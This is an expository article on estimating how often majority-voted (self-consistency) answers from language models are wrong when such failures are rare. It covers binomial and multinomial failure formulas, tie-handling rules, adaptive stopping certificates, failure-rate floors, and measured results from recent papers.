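# Estimating rare failure probabilities of language models under majority voting

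## The quantity to be estimated

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question several times. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is a common procedure that runs the model K times and returns the most frequent answer. It usually makes fewer mistakes than a single run. Estimating rare failure probabilities under majority voting means finding out how often the voted answer is wrong when that happens on, say, one question in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, and the evaluator can make only a limited number of model calls.

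Rates that small matter when a model answers many questions. Engineers describe reliability by counting nines. Three nines means 99.9% accuracy, a failure rate of 10⁻³, and five nines means 99.999%, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. Over a million questions, the first system fails 1,000 times and the second 10 times. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use this comparison in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to argue that near-perfect benchmark scores hide large differences. For example, GPT-5.2 Thinking passed 99.9441% of OpenAI's internal safety tests, but at that rate a million queries would still produce more than 500 violations. Short benchmarks can't reliably reveal these differences, since a three-nines system gets a perfect score on 300 questions about 74% of the time.

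### Repeated sampling and the vote

The method dates from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 outputs for each question, extracted the final answer from each and returned the most frequent one. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning about a hard problem reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the output gave 74.1%, so it did not improve on a plain count.

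That paper notes that voting needs final answers from a fixed set, so that a program can decide whether two of them are the same; open-ended text would need some other measure of agreement. It also reports that most of the gain from voting came within the first 5 or 10 outputs. However, the vote was still wrong on about a quarter of the questions in that setting, so the result gives little evidence about how a failure rate of one in ten thousand changes as K grows.

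The procedure has hardly changed since. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took a vote over 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics questions. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so in the other 57% no way of counting the responses could have produced it.

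### Why a model's answers vary

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each step depends on the tokens already chosen, so one different token early on can change the whole chain of reasoning. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the sampler always picks the most likely one.

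In practice, a model's runs can differ even at temperature 0. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight tasks with deterministic settings and saw accuracy differ by up to 15% between runs. A 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, attributes most of this to rounding: computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. The same question can therefore get slightly different token probabilities from one minute to the next. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such shifts across several kinds of hardware and found that they matter for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and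 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

The variation that remains at temperature 0 does not matter for voting, because a vote among K near-copies of one answer would be pointless. Voting systems therefore sample at a higher temperature. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that at temperature 0 the answer changes only on the few items where the model is nearly tied between two options, whereas ordinary sampling can change it wherever the model is less than certain. Some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0. Kim and colleagues followed each model's recommended settings, which were 0.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A failure rate applies to one such combination of model, prompt and settings.

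### Inputs, generations and votes

An *input* is one question or task instance for the model. Inputs come from an *input distribution* P, which the evaluator has to state because the failure rate depends on both P and the model. Kim and colleagues built theirs by turning the names and numbers in word problems into variables. One template asks for the combined length of a sea animal's remoras (fish that cling to it) as a percentage of the animal's length. Ten names, three animals and three numerical variables give 90,000 versions, all equally likely under P. Real users would not spread their questions so evenly, and the failure rate on their questions could be quite different.

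A *generation* is the output of one model call on one input, and K is the number of generations whose answers count in one vote. The evaluator must decide what counts as an answer. Kim and colleagues told the models to put the final answer in a box, read it from there, and accepted "10%" when the stored answer was 10. Ma and Zhang gave no vote to a response without a usable answer. An evaluator who counted such a response as wrong would get a different failure rate from the same text.

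The vote commonly follows one of two rules. A *plurality vote* returns the most frequent answer. A *strict majority* requires more than half of the votes, and the vote fails if no answer gets them. The literature uses "majority voting" for both, but the rule that Wang and colleagues wrote down is a plurality. Kim and colleagues print several sets of eight independent generations by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on a single input, and three of them show how the rules can give different results.

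| Question (correct answer) | The eight answers | Plurality | Strict majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remoras' share of a dolphin's length, in per cent (25) | 25 three times; 24.7 twice; 24.75, 24.73 and 24.72 once each | 25, correct | None, so a failure |
| Minutes for mist to cover a city (231) | 229.5 five times; 231 three times | 229.5, wrong | 229.5, wrong |
| Students who like to play music (1) | 5 three times; 7 twice; 1 twice; 11 once | 5, wrong | None, so a failure |

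In the dolphin problem, only three of eight generations are right, so strict majority fails. Plurality succeeds because the wrong answers split over different roundings of an incorrect division. In the mist problem, three of eight are also right, but the other five contain the same multiplication error, so both rules fail. When an input has only one possible wrong answer, the wrong votes cannot split, and the two rules agree except on ties. An answer with more than half of the votes is also the most frequent one, so the failure rate is never lower under strict majority than under plurality.

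The failure probability also depends on how ties are counted, so any figure for an even K has to come with its tie rule. Kim and colleagues count ties as failures. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that, for questions with two possible answers, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it if a fair coin settles ties. For example, if each generation is wrong on an input with probability 0.1, then with K = 2 and a fair coin for ties, the vote is also wrong with probability 0.1. If ties count as failures, the vote is wrong whenever either generation is wrong, which has probability 0.19.

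### The vote failure rate

The *per-input error probability* e(x) is the probability that a single generation on input x gives a wrong answer. We cannot observe e(x) directly, but five wrong answers out of eight on the mist problem suggest a value around 0.6. With only eight generations, the true value could be much lower or higher.

A *vote failure* is the event that the voted answer on an input is wrong. Write v_K(x) for the probability of that event on input x with K fresh generations. The *vote failure rate* μ_K is the average of v_K(x) over the input distribution:

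μ_K = Σₓ P(x) · v_K(x)

With K = 1, the vote is just the single answer, so v_1(x) = e(x) and μ_1 is the single-call failure rate. For larger K, v_K(x) depends on e(x) and, under plurality, on how the wrong answers are distributed.

The definition treats the K generations as independent once the input is fixed. Liu states the same assumption and lists ways it can fail, such as hidden reuse of server state between calls or feedback from one call to the next. A new model version has a new μ_K, which requires a new measurement.

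### Two sources of chance

Suppose an evaluator picks an input at random, runs a vote on it and records a failure. Chance entered twice. It decided which input came up, and it decided which generations the model produced on that input. For a single call, the variance splits into two parts accordingly. Liu gives the identity for success probabilities, and for error probabilities it reads

μ_1(1 − μ_1) = Var[e(x)] + E[e(x)(1 − e(x))]

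where the first term on the right measures how much inputs differ from one another, and the second how much the answers to one input vary from call to call.

The following example uses an invented population of inputs. Its true failure rates are known exactly, which is never so for a real model, so it can also be used to check estimation methods. There are three kinds of input, and each input has one possible wrong answer.

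| Kind of input | Share of inputs | e(x) | Inputs per million | Expected wrong single answers per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.001 | 990,000 | 990 |
| Shaky | 0.95% | 0.1 | 9,500 | 950 |
| Hard | 0.05% | 0.9 | 500 | 450 |

The single-call failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.0095 × 0.1 + 0.0005 × 0.9 = 0.00239, or 0.239%. The hard inputs make up one in two thousand inputs but produce about 19% of the wrong answers. Such inputs are plausible, since Kim and colleagues found real failures concentrated on a small subset of inputs.

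In this population, differences between inputs account for about 21% of the variance in whether a single call is wrong, and variation between calls on the same input accounts for the other 79%. As a result, after one wrong answer, a second call on the same input is wrong about 21% of the time, compared with 0.239% for a call on a newly chosen input. Two calls on the same input are therefore far from independent tests of the system.

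The distinction between the two terms also matters for how an evaluator allocates calls. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to model evaluation, recommends resampling answers to reduce the variance of a score, which reduces the second term but not the first. A random sample of a thousand inputs from the invented population contains no hard input about 61% of the time, and in that case no number of further calls on the same inputs will reveal one.

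### Three questions

The direct way to estimate μ_K at a given K is to draw inputs, run a fresh vote of K calls on each and count the failures. This is wasteful, so evaluators prefer to store several generations for each input and simulate votes from them, which introduces its own errors.

The single-call failure rate does not determine μ_K at values of K larger than anyone has run. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs five populations that all have a single-call accuracy of 75%. As the number of votes rises, accuracy stays constant in one, falls quickly in another, and dips and then recovers in a third. In the invented population, the failure rate falls at first and then levels off, because more votes do not help on inputs that the model gets wrong nine times out of ten.

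The *budget*, the total number of model calls available, limits how small a failure rate can be detected. A fresh vote on one input takes K calls, so 100,000 calls allow 6,250 votes at K = 16. A system that is 99.999% reliable would most likely have no failures in that many votes.

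## What voting does to a single input

Each extra vote uses part of the budget, and its effect depends on the input. In the invented population, voting almost eliminates failures on the shaky inputs, which a single call gets wrong 10% of the time, but makes failure almost certain on the hard inputs, which a single call gets wrong 90% of the time.

### Two possible answers

Take an input with one right answer and one possible wrong answer, and write e for its per-input error probability e(x). The K generations are independent, so the probability that exactly j of them are wrong is C(K, j) · e^j · (1 − e)^(K−j), where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j generations out of K. If ties count as failures, the vote fails when at least half of the generations are wrong:

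v_K = Σ C(K, j) · e^j · (1 − e)^(K−j), summed over every j from K/2 to K

Statisticians call this sum a binomial tail. With e = 0.1 and K = 4, it has three terms: 0.0486 for two wrong answers, 0.0036 for three and 0.0001 for four. They add up to 0.0523.

| Votes K | Failure probability, e = 0.1 | Failure probability, e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 5.23% | 99.63% |
| 8 | 0.50% | 99.957% |
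| 16 | 0.0061% | 99.9994% |

On the shaky input, going from 8 votes to 16 divides the failure probability by about 80. On the hard input, replacing a single call with a vote of 16 lowers the probability of a correct answer from one in ten to about six in a million.

The switch from helping to hurting happens at e = 1/2. To see why, take an odd K, written as 2m + 1, and add two more votes. They can change the result only if the first K votes were one apart. If the wrong answer led by one, two right votes turn a failure into a success. If the right answer led by one, two wrong votes do the opposite. The difference between the probabilities of these two events gives the change in the failure probability:

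v_(K+2) − v_K = −C(2m + 1, m) · (e(1 − e))^(m+1) · (1 − 2e)

Only the last factor can change sign, so each extra pair of votes lowers the failure probability when e < 1/2 and raises it when e > 1/2. When e = 1/2, a majority vote fails half the time for every odd K. In *Certified Self-Consistency*, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) trace the underlying result to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The effect of voting on a whole population therefore depends on how many inputs have e below 1/2 and how many have e above it.

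When a model is right on an input only slightly more often than the threshold, the majority's accuracy rises slowly as votes are added. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, calculate that a model that picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time needs 40 votes for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

### Several wrong answers

Questions with free-form answers usually allow many different wrong ones. Write p_a for the probability that a generation gives answer a. The error probability e is then the sum of p_a over all the wrong answers. The binomial formula gives way to the multinomial one, in which a particular set of vote counts n_1, …, n_k has probability

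K! / (n_1! · … · n_k!) · p_1^(n_1) · … · p_k^(n_k)

When the plurality answer wins and ties count as failures, v_K is the sum of these probabilities over every set of counts in which some wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the right one. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan compute sums of this kind exactly for up to about 50 votes. Beyond that, there are too many possible sets of counts to sum over.

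As in the dolphin problem, the right answer can win with fewer than half of the votes. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, give the example of a model that answers a question with 111 in 40% of generations, 1 in 25%, 2 in 20% and 702 in 15%. If 111 is right, then e = 0.6, and a plurality vote of 100 generations returns 111 about 96% of the time. If the wrong 60% all went to a single answer, e would still be 0.6, but the vote would fail about 98% of the time.

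Under plurality voting, the right answer wins in the long run if it is the most probable answer, even if its probability is only 10%. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, call a question "aligned" with a model if the right answer is the model's most probable answer, and "misaligned" otherwise. More votes lead plurality to the right answer on aligned questions and to a wrong one on misaligned questions. Under strict majority, the threshold stays at e = 1/2 however the wrong answers split, so in the example with 111, a strict majority of 100 votes fails about 98% of the time.

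### How fast the vote settles

Let p₁ be the probability of the model's most probable answer and p₂ that of the second most probable. A simple bound limits the probability that the second answer gets at least as many of the K votes as the first:

P(second answer ties or leads) ≤ exp(−K(√p₁ − √p₂)²)

The argument is short. Give each vote a weight: 1/s if it is for the first answer, s if it is for the second and 1 otherwise, where s = √(p₁/p₂). Multiply the weights of all K votes. The product is at least 1 whenever the second answer ties or leads, so the probability of that event cannot exceed the average value of the product. A single weight averages

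p₁/s + p₂·s + (1 − p₁ − p₂) = 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²

Because the votes are independent, the expected value of the product is the K-th power of this number. The bound then follows because 1 − x ≤ exp(−x).

When there are several wrong answers, the vote can fail by returning any of them. In *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) add one such term for each wrong answer. They also prove that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the probability that the vote returns the right answer is at most the same exponential, computed from those two answers' probabilities. Feng and colleagues use a single term for the most likely wrong answer, with a correction to the rate that shrinks as K grows.

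Feng and colleagues call (√p₁ − √p₂)² the margin. A small margin means slow convergence, as the number of votes that the bound requires for a 1% chance of failure shows:

| p₁ | p₂ | Margin | Votes that bring the bound to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.400 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.0202 | 228 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.00147 | 3,129 |

The first answer's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of votes K, while the random fluctuation around it grows in proportion to √K. When the gap between p₁ and p₂ is small, it takes many votes for the lead to exceed the fluctuation. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

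The bound is loose, which matters when failures are rare. For the shaky input it gives 0.17% at K = 16, which is 27 times the exact figure of 0.0061%. Five votes bring that input's true failure probability below 1%, but the bound guarantees this only from 12 votes. Part of the gap comes from the last step of the argument. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that the error's long-run decay rate is −log(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²), which is always a little larger than the margin. The exact formula is the better choice when K is small and the probabilities are known, and the bound is useful for judging how K has to scale.

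Feng and colleagues tested the rate on real models. For four combinations of model and benchmark, they drew 100 samples per question, estimated the margin from them, and measured how quickly the vote's chance of missing the most probable answer shrank as K grew. The measured decay rate correlated closely with the margin (0.86 to 1.00) and was 1.22 to 1.54 times as large. A ratio above 1 is expected because the theory gives an upper bound on the error. The margins are themselves estimates, and estimating the underlying answer probabilities from far fewer samples is much harder.

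### Ties and the parity of K

On the shaky input, most of the failures in the first table are ties. At K = 4, two-two splits account for 0.0486 of the 0.0523, and even at K = 16 ties make up about 90% of the total. If a fair coin settled ties, the failure probabilities would fall by nearly half.

| Votes K (e = 0.1) | Ties count as failures | A fair coin settles ties |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.80% | 2.80% |
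| 4 | 5.23% | 2.80% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 15 | 0.0034% | 0.0034% |
| 16 | 0.0061% | 0.0034% |
| 17 | 0.0011% | 0.0011% |

If ties count as failures, adding a fourth vote nearly doubles the failure probability, and adding a fifth divides it by six. A reader who sees a failure probability of 5.23% for one system at K = 4 and 0.86% for another at K = 5 might conclude that the second system uses a much better model, even though both could use the same one.

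If a fair coin breaks ties, adding a fourth vote to three leaves the failure probability unchanged. The fourth vote can change the result only if the first three split two to one. If the right answer led, a wrong fourth vote makes a tie, and the coin turns half of those successes into failures. If the wrong answer led, a right fourth vote makes a tie, and the coin turns half of those failures into successes. These two cases are equally probable, so their effects cancel. The same is true for every even K. Liu notes that returning the first answer in a tie is as fair as a coin, because either answer is equally likely to have come first.

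Counting ties as failures also lowers the value of e above which the vote is worse than a single call. At K = 4 this threshold is about 0.23, compared with 0.5 under a fair coin. It rises as K grows, reaching about 0.46 at K = 16. Kim and colleagues, who use this tie rule, report results at K = 4, 16 and 24. These are all even, so the rule applies to each, but a system that takes 5 or 15 votes needs a separate calculation before it can be compared with them.

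Plurality votes can also tie among several answers. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) lists three ways to handle a tie: report that there is no consensus, ask the model again until the tie breaks, or pick one of the leading answers at random. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) used 50 votes per question and found ties in 7.5% of runs on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and in 0.8% of runs on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Its code broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered answer, which favours small numbers on AIME. Breaking ties at random instead changed the study's main statistic by at most 0.009.

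*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) corrects its first version, which described random tie-breaking although the code sorted the tied answers and returned the first. Across 5,000 random tie-breaks, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 64 votes on 198 problems ranged from 36.2% to 38.3%. That range of about two percentage points is negligible in a study of hard questions, but it is larger than the entire failure rate of a 99% reliable system. Whether tie-breaking matters in a study of rare failures depends on how often ties occur there. A 99% reliable system would have far fewer ties, but most of its failures could be ties, as they are on the shaky input.

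### Voting that stops early

Voting with a fixed K uses as many calls on an easy input as on a hard one. Adaptive rules draw one generation at a time and stop when the answers agree enough. These rules have different guarantees about the answer they return.

Komiyama and colleagues named Best-of-∞ after the accuracy that voting would reach with unlimited generations. After each answer, their procedure calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the answers so far support the claim that the leading answer is the model's most probable one, allowing for answers that have not yet appeared. It stops when the Bayes factor passes a chosen threshold or when it reaches a maximum number of generations. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, gpt-oss-20b needed about 3 generations per problem on average to match the accuracy of a fixed vote of 10, and about 10 to match a fixed vote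 of 100. The reduction in tokens was smaller, because the problems that stop early also tend to have short answers.

The paper's theorem states that the procedure returns the most probable answer with probability 1 as both the threshold and the maximum grow without limit. It gives no error level for practical settings, which matters for rare failures. In the paper's illustration, the procedure stops after three identical answers. On the shaky input, the first three answers are all wrong one time in a thousand, so a rule that stops there fails at least 0.1% of the time, about 16 times as often as a fixed vote of 16 that counts ties as failures.

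The Martingale Majority Certificate, by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, lets the user choose an error level, ε. It keeps a score that starts at 1. A vote for the leader multiplies the score by a factor above 1, and a vote for a rival by a factor below 1, for example 1.5 and 0.5. If the leader and the rival are equally probable, the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a score ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. The user can therefore check after every answer without inflating the error, unlike with an ordinary significance test. With these example factors and ε = 0.05, eight votes in a row for the leader raise the score to 25.6, past the threshold of 1/ε = 20.

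The procedure keeps two scores, one for the leader against the runner-up and one for the leader against all the other answers together, and stops when both reach 1/ε. The guarantee is that the answer it stops on differs from the model's most probable answer with probability at most ε. If the budget runs out first, it returns the leader without a certificate. The expected number of votes is roughly

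2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² · log(1/ε)

For the shaky input, this gives about 7 votes at ε = 0.1 and about 36 at ε = 10⁻⁵. For p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.40, it gives more than 1,500 votes even at ε = 0.1.

Comparing an answer with all the others combined works poorly when a model produces many different wrong answers. An answer with a probability of 24% may be far more probable than any other answer and still less probable than the rest combined. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this case in *CITE*. It checks whether an answer the user named in advance is the most probable one. The test compares that answer with the strongest rival so far, using the same kind of score, and also checks that no answer yet to appear could be more probable. For example, at ε = 0.05, after 12 generations the method's upper bound on the probability of any answer that has not appeared is about 35%, so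 the named answer's probability must be reliably above that to pass.

The probability that CITE ever certifies an answer that is not the single most probable one is at most ε, no matter when the user stops. The number of generations it needs does not depend on how many different answers are possible. In one simulation with many scattered answers, CITE certified the right target in 93% of runs within 512 generations, while the Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs even with 2,048. The user must choose the answer without looking at the votes that test it. Certifying whichever answer leads needs a further correction, and Ota and colleagues leave open whether the method would stay as efficient with that correction.

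These rules all concern the model's most probable answer, and none uses the right answer. Ota and colleagues call their certificate "logically distinct from" correctness. On the hard input, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.9, so a valid procedure will soon certify it, and lowering ε only makes that certificate more reliable. An evaluator who counts certified answers as successes would miss the inputs that voting cannot fix. In Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's experiment on MATH-500, their rule at ε = 0.1 cut the average number of generations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 100 to 74.9 and left accuracy unchanged at 62.2%. That accuracy covers both certified answers and questions on which the budget ran out, but the model's most probable answer is wrong on at least some of the remaining 38%.

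## How the failure rate changes across many inputs as K grows

As K grows, voting pushes some inputs towards certain success and others towards certain failure. The vote failure rate μ_K averages over both, so how it changes with K depends on how common each kind is in the input distribution. The table below shows this exactly for the invented population, multiplying the number of inputs per million in each group by that group's failure probability and counting ties as failures.

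| Votes K | Failures on easy inputs | On shaky inputs | On hard inputs | Total per million | μ_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 950 | 450 | 2,390 | 0.239% |
| 4 | 6 | 497 | 498 | 1,001 | 0.100% |
| 8 | under 0.001 | 48 | 500 | 548 | 0.055% |
| 16 | under 0.001 | 0.6 | 500 | 501 | 0.050% |

With a single call, the easy inputs produce the most failures (41%) because there are so many of them. Four votes remove nearly all of these, since the vote fails on an easy input only if at least two of the four calls fail. At K = 4 the shaky and hard inputs each produce about half of the failures, and at K = 8 the hard inputs produce 91%. Going from 8 votes to 16 doubles the number of calls and removes only about 9% of the remaining failures. Failures on the hard inputs rise from 450 per million with a single call to 500 per million with 16 votes.

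### The floor

Since plurality settles on the model's most probable answer, v_K(x) goes to 0 on aligned inputs, where that answer is right, and to 1 on misaligned ones. If the right answer and one wrong answer are exactly equally probable and lead all the others, the limit is 1/2. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* proves these three limits for questions with one dominant wrong answer. Averaging them over the input distribution gives the floor:

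μ_∞ = (share of inputs whose most probable answer is wrong) + ½ · (share of inputs with such an exact tie)

In the invented population, the most probable answer is wrong only for the hard inputs, so the plurality floor is 0.05%. Under strict majority, the floor is the share of inputs with e(x) above 1/2, again with half weight for inputs exactly at 1/2. This floor can be higher because it includes inputs like the one that gives 111 in 40% of generations, which doesn't count towards the plurality floor.

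The total effect of unlimited voting is a difference between gains and losses:

μ_1 − μ_∞ = Σ P(x) · e(x) over aligned inputs − Σ P(x) · (1 − e(x)) over misaligned inputs

As K grows, majority voting eliminates the failures on aligned inputs and the occasional successes on misaligned ones. Per million inputs in the invented population, it removes 1,940 failures and adds 50. If all of a model's failures came from misaligned inputs, voting would raise its failure rate.

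The inputs with e(x) near 1/2 determine how many votes it takes for the failure rate to get close to its floor. The invented population has no such inputs, so its failure rate has almost stopped changing by K = 16. With two possible answers and ties counted as failures, an input with e = 0.4 fails 52% of the time at K = 4, 41% at K = 8 and 28% at K = 16. With enough votes, such an input would almost never fail, but at K = 16 it contributes to the overall failure rate much as a hard input does.

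### Measured failure rates

Kim and colleagues measured how the failure rate of real models changes with K. They used nine templates, each with about 100,000 versions of one word problem, and estimated the failure rate on each template separately. They simulated the votes by drawing from 16 stored generations per input for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 40 for gpt-oss-20b, which adds an error of its own. The estimates for Qwen are:

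| Template | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | Reduction from K = 4 to K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: remoras on a sea animal | 0.150% | 0.090% | 0.061% | 2.4 times |
| 1: mist covering a city | 0.179% | 0.043% | 0.022% | 8.3 times |
| 2: rolling a die | 12.5% | 9.1% | 7.2% | 1.7 times |
| 3: students' hobbies | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0.93% | 4.7 times |
| 4: popping popcorn | 7.8% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 1.7 times |
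| 5: sugar and water | 0.295% | 0.074% | 0.020% | 15 times |
| 6: harvesting fruit | 0.440% | 0.350% | 0.308% | 1.4 times |
| 7: juggling balls | 0.228% | 0.146% | 0.114% | 2.0 times |
| 8: objects on trays | 0.020% | none seen | none seen | |

The same change in K divides the failure rate by 15 on the sugar template but by less than 2 on the popcorn template. Going from 4 votes to 16 divides the failure probability by about 850 on a shaky input with e = 0.1 and barely changes it on a hard input. The reductions in the table lie between these extremes, as we would expect if the templates contained shaky and hard inputs in different proportions.

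The ranking of templates 0 and 5 by failure rate reverses as K grows. At K = 4 the sugar template fails about twice as often as the remora template, and at K = 16 it fails a third as often. Their 99% confidence intervals do not overlap at any of the three values of K, so sampling noise does not explain the reversal.

Comparisons between models can change in the same way. The estimates for gpt-oss-20b, run with low reasoning effort, use larger votes:

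| Template | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: remoras on a sea animal | 0.052% | 0.025% | 0.017% |
| 2: rolling a die | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 4: popping popcorn | 1.09% | 0.37% | 0.23% |
| 7: juggling balls | 0.142% | 0.052% | 0.034% |
| 8: objects on trays | 0.349% | 0.161% | 0.112% |

On the juggling template, Qwen and gpt-oss have nearly the same failure rate at K = 8 (0.146% and 0.142%), but at K = 16 gpt-oss fails less than half as often as Qwen.

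The measurements do not show a floor for gpt-oss's failure rate, which fell by a further 26% to 38% on every template between K = 16 and K = 24. Using the rate at K = 24 would therefore probably overestimate the floor. Qwen's fruit template comes closest to levelling off, with a fall of 12% between K = 8 and K = 16.

Kim and colleagues left out the template-model pairs for which they saw no failures in about 100,000 inputs. For gpt-oss these were templates 1, 3, 5 and 6, so the second table shows it only on its harder templates. They describe the error rates as well below 1%, but at K = 16 Qwen still gets 7.2% of the die problems and 4.5% of the popcorn problems wrong. Those two templates are weak evidence of how voting behaves in a highly reliable system. The remora, mist and sugar templates, with error rates between 0.02% and 0.06% at K = 16, are closer to that case.

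### Failures on a few parameter values

The failures that survive voting are concentrated on certain inputs. In the sugar template, a person mixes teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio, and each number in the ratio ranges from 1 to 15. Kim and colleagues found that the number for water was 1 in 86% of Qwen's failures, compared with the 7% expected from an even spread. In these cases the model often converts the cup of water into teaspoons, which the problem doesn't ask for. In the juggling template, the share of blue balls was 2/7 in 82% of gpt-oss's failures, though 31 fractions were possible. In one example the model calculates 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

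Failures are spread roughly evenly over the names, drinks and places in the problems, because these details hardly matter. Hard inputs therefore come in groups that share the same calculation. If the model gets a calculation wrong for Katy and coffee, it will probably get it wrong for Sophie and tea.

Kim and colleagues measured the concentration as the total variation distance between the distribution of failures over a parameter's values and an even spread. This distance adds up the excess share of failures on each value that has more than an even share. It is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 when all failures fall on a single value out of many. Each score below is for the highest-scoring parameter in its template.

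| Model and template | Smallest K | Middle K | Largest K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2: die (K = 4, 8, 16) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, 4: popcorn (K = 4, 8, 16) | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Qwen, 5: sugar (K = 4, 8, 16) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss, 4: popcorn (K = 8, 16, 24) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss, 7: juggling (K = 8, 16, 24) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

For gpt-oss the score rises with K on all five templates. For Qwen it rises on every template with failures at all three values of K except the popcorn one, where it stays about the same. Kim and colleagues conclude that larger votes filter out incidental errors and leave the systematic ones, which is what the invented population would lead one to expect. (The paper labels the same Gemini scores K = 16 in one table and K = 24 in another, so its Gemini results can't be used for this trend.)

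Part of the rise in the score may come from the small number of failures. The sugar template has 101,250 versions, so a failure rate of 0.020% means only about 20 failures in one pass over them. Twenty failures scattered at random over a parameter with 50 values, such as this template's multiplier, would give a score of about 0.67. The observed 0.94 is well above that, but the score would have risen somewhat even if the remaining failures were random. The die template's score also rose, and small numbers don't explain that rise because the template still produces about 6,000 failures per pass at K = 16.

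### When most questions get worse and the average improves

On very hard questions, most inputs can be misaligned. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* took 64 samples per question from two small models on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. For each question, it compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a 64-vote plurality. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. However, average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

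Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions if the losses are small and the gains are large. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time on six questions and 75% of the time on four others. A single call is right 36% of the time on average. With many votes, the model gets the six questions wrong and the four right, so its average accuracy rises to 40%, even though voting lowered its accuracy on six of the ten questions.

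If the right answer to a question is not the most probable one, its probability is below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 percentage points. If it is the most probable of four options, its probability is above 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by up to 75 points. The largest losses in the study were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

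The increase in Qwen's average also depends on the question set. On the 151 questions set aside as a test set before anyone looked at them, Qwen's average accuracy was 31.8% with and without voting, but voting still lowered accuracy on 60.3% of them. Llama's average on these questions rose from 25.2% to 30.5%. Because Llama started barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, Qwen's results are the stronger evidence of harm.

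### When wrong answers agree

A model's samples often agree on a wrong answer when the questions are hard. In the GPQA study, at least three quarters of Qwen's samples gave the same answer on 59 of the 198 questions, and that answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's samples agreed this often on 35 questions, and the shared answer was right on 28.6% of them.

The paper also cites a study of stronger models, in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several wordings with the same meaning. The models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60% of their errors came with a consistency score of at least 0.8, and 77.7% of those errors were identical in every wording. The study varied the wording instead of resampling one prompt, so it does not give e(x) for a fixed input, but it suggests that consistent errors are not confined to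 small models.

Wrong votes may agree because one wrong answer has a high probability on that question, so independent generations often return it. Or the generations may depend on one another in some further way, which would violate the independence assumption behind the formula for the floor. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* tried to separate these two explanations. It took questions on which a model had produced several runs of votes and held out a run whose most common answer was wrong. It used the other runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer, simulated independent votes with those frequencies, and compared the winning wrong answer's share of the votes in the simulation and in the held-out run.

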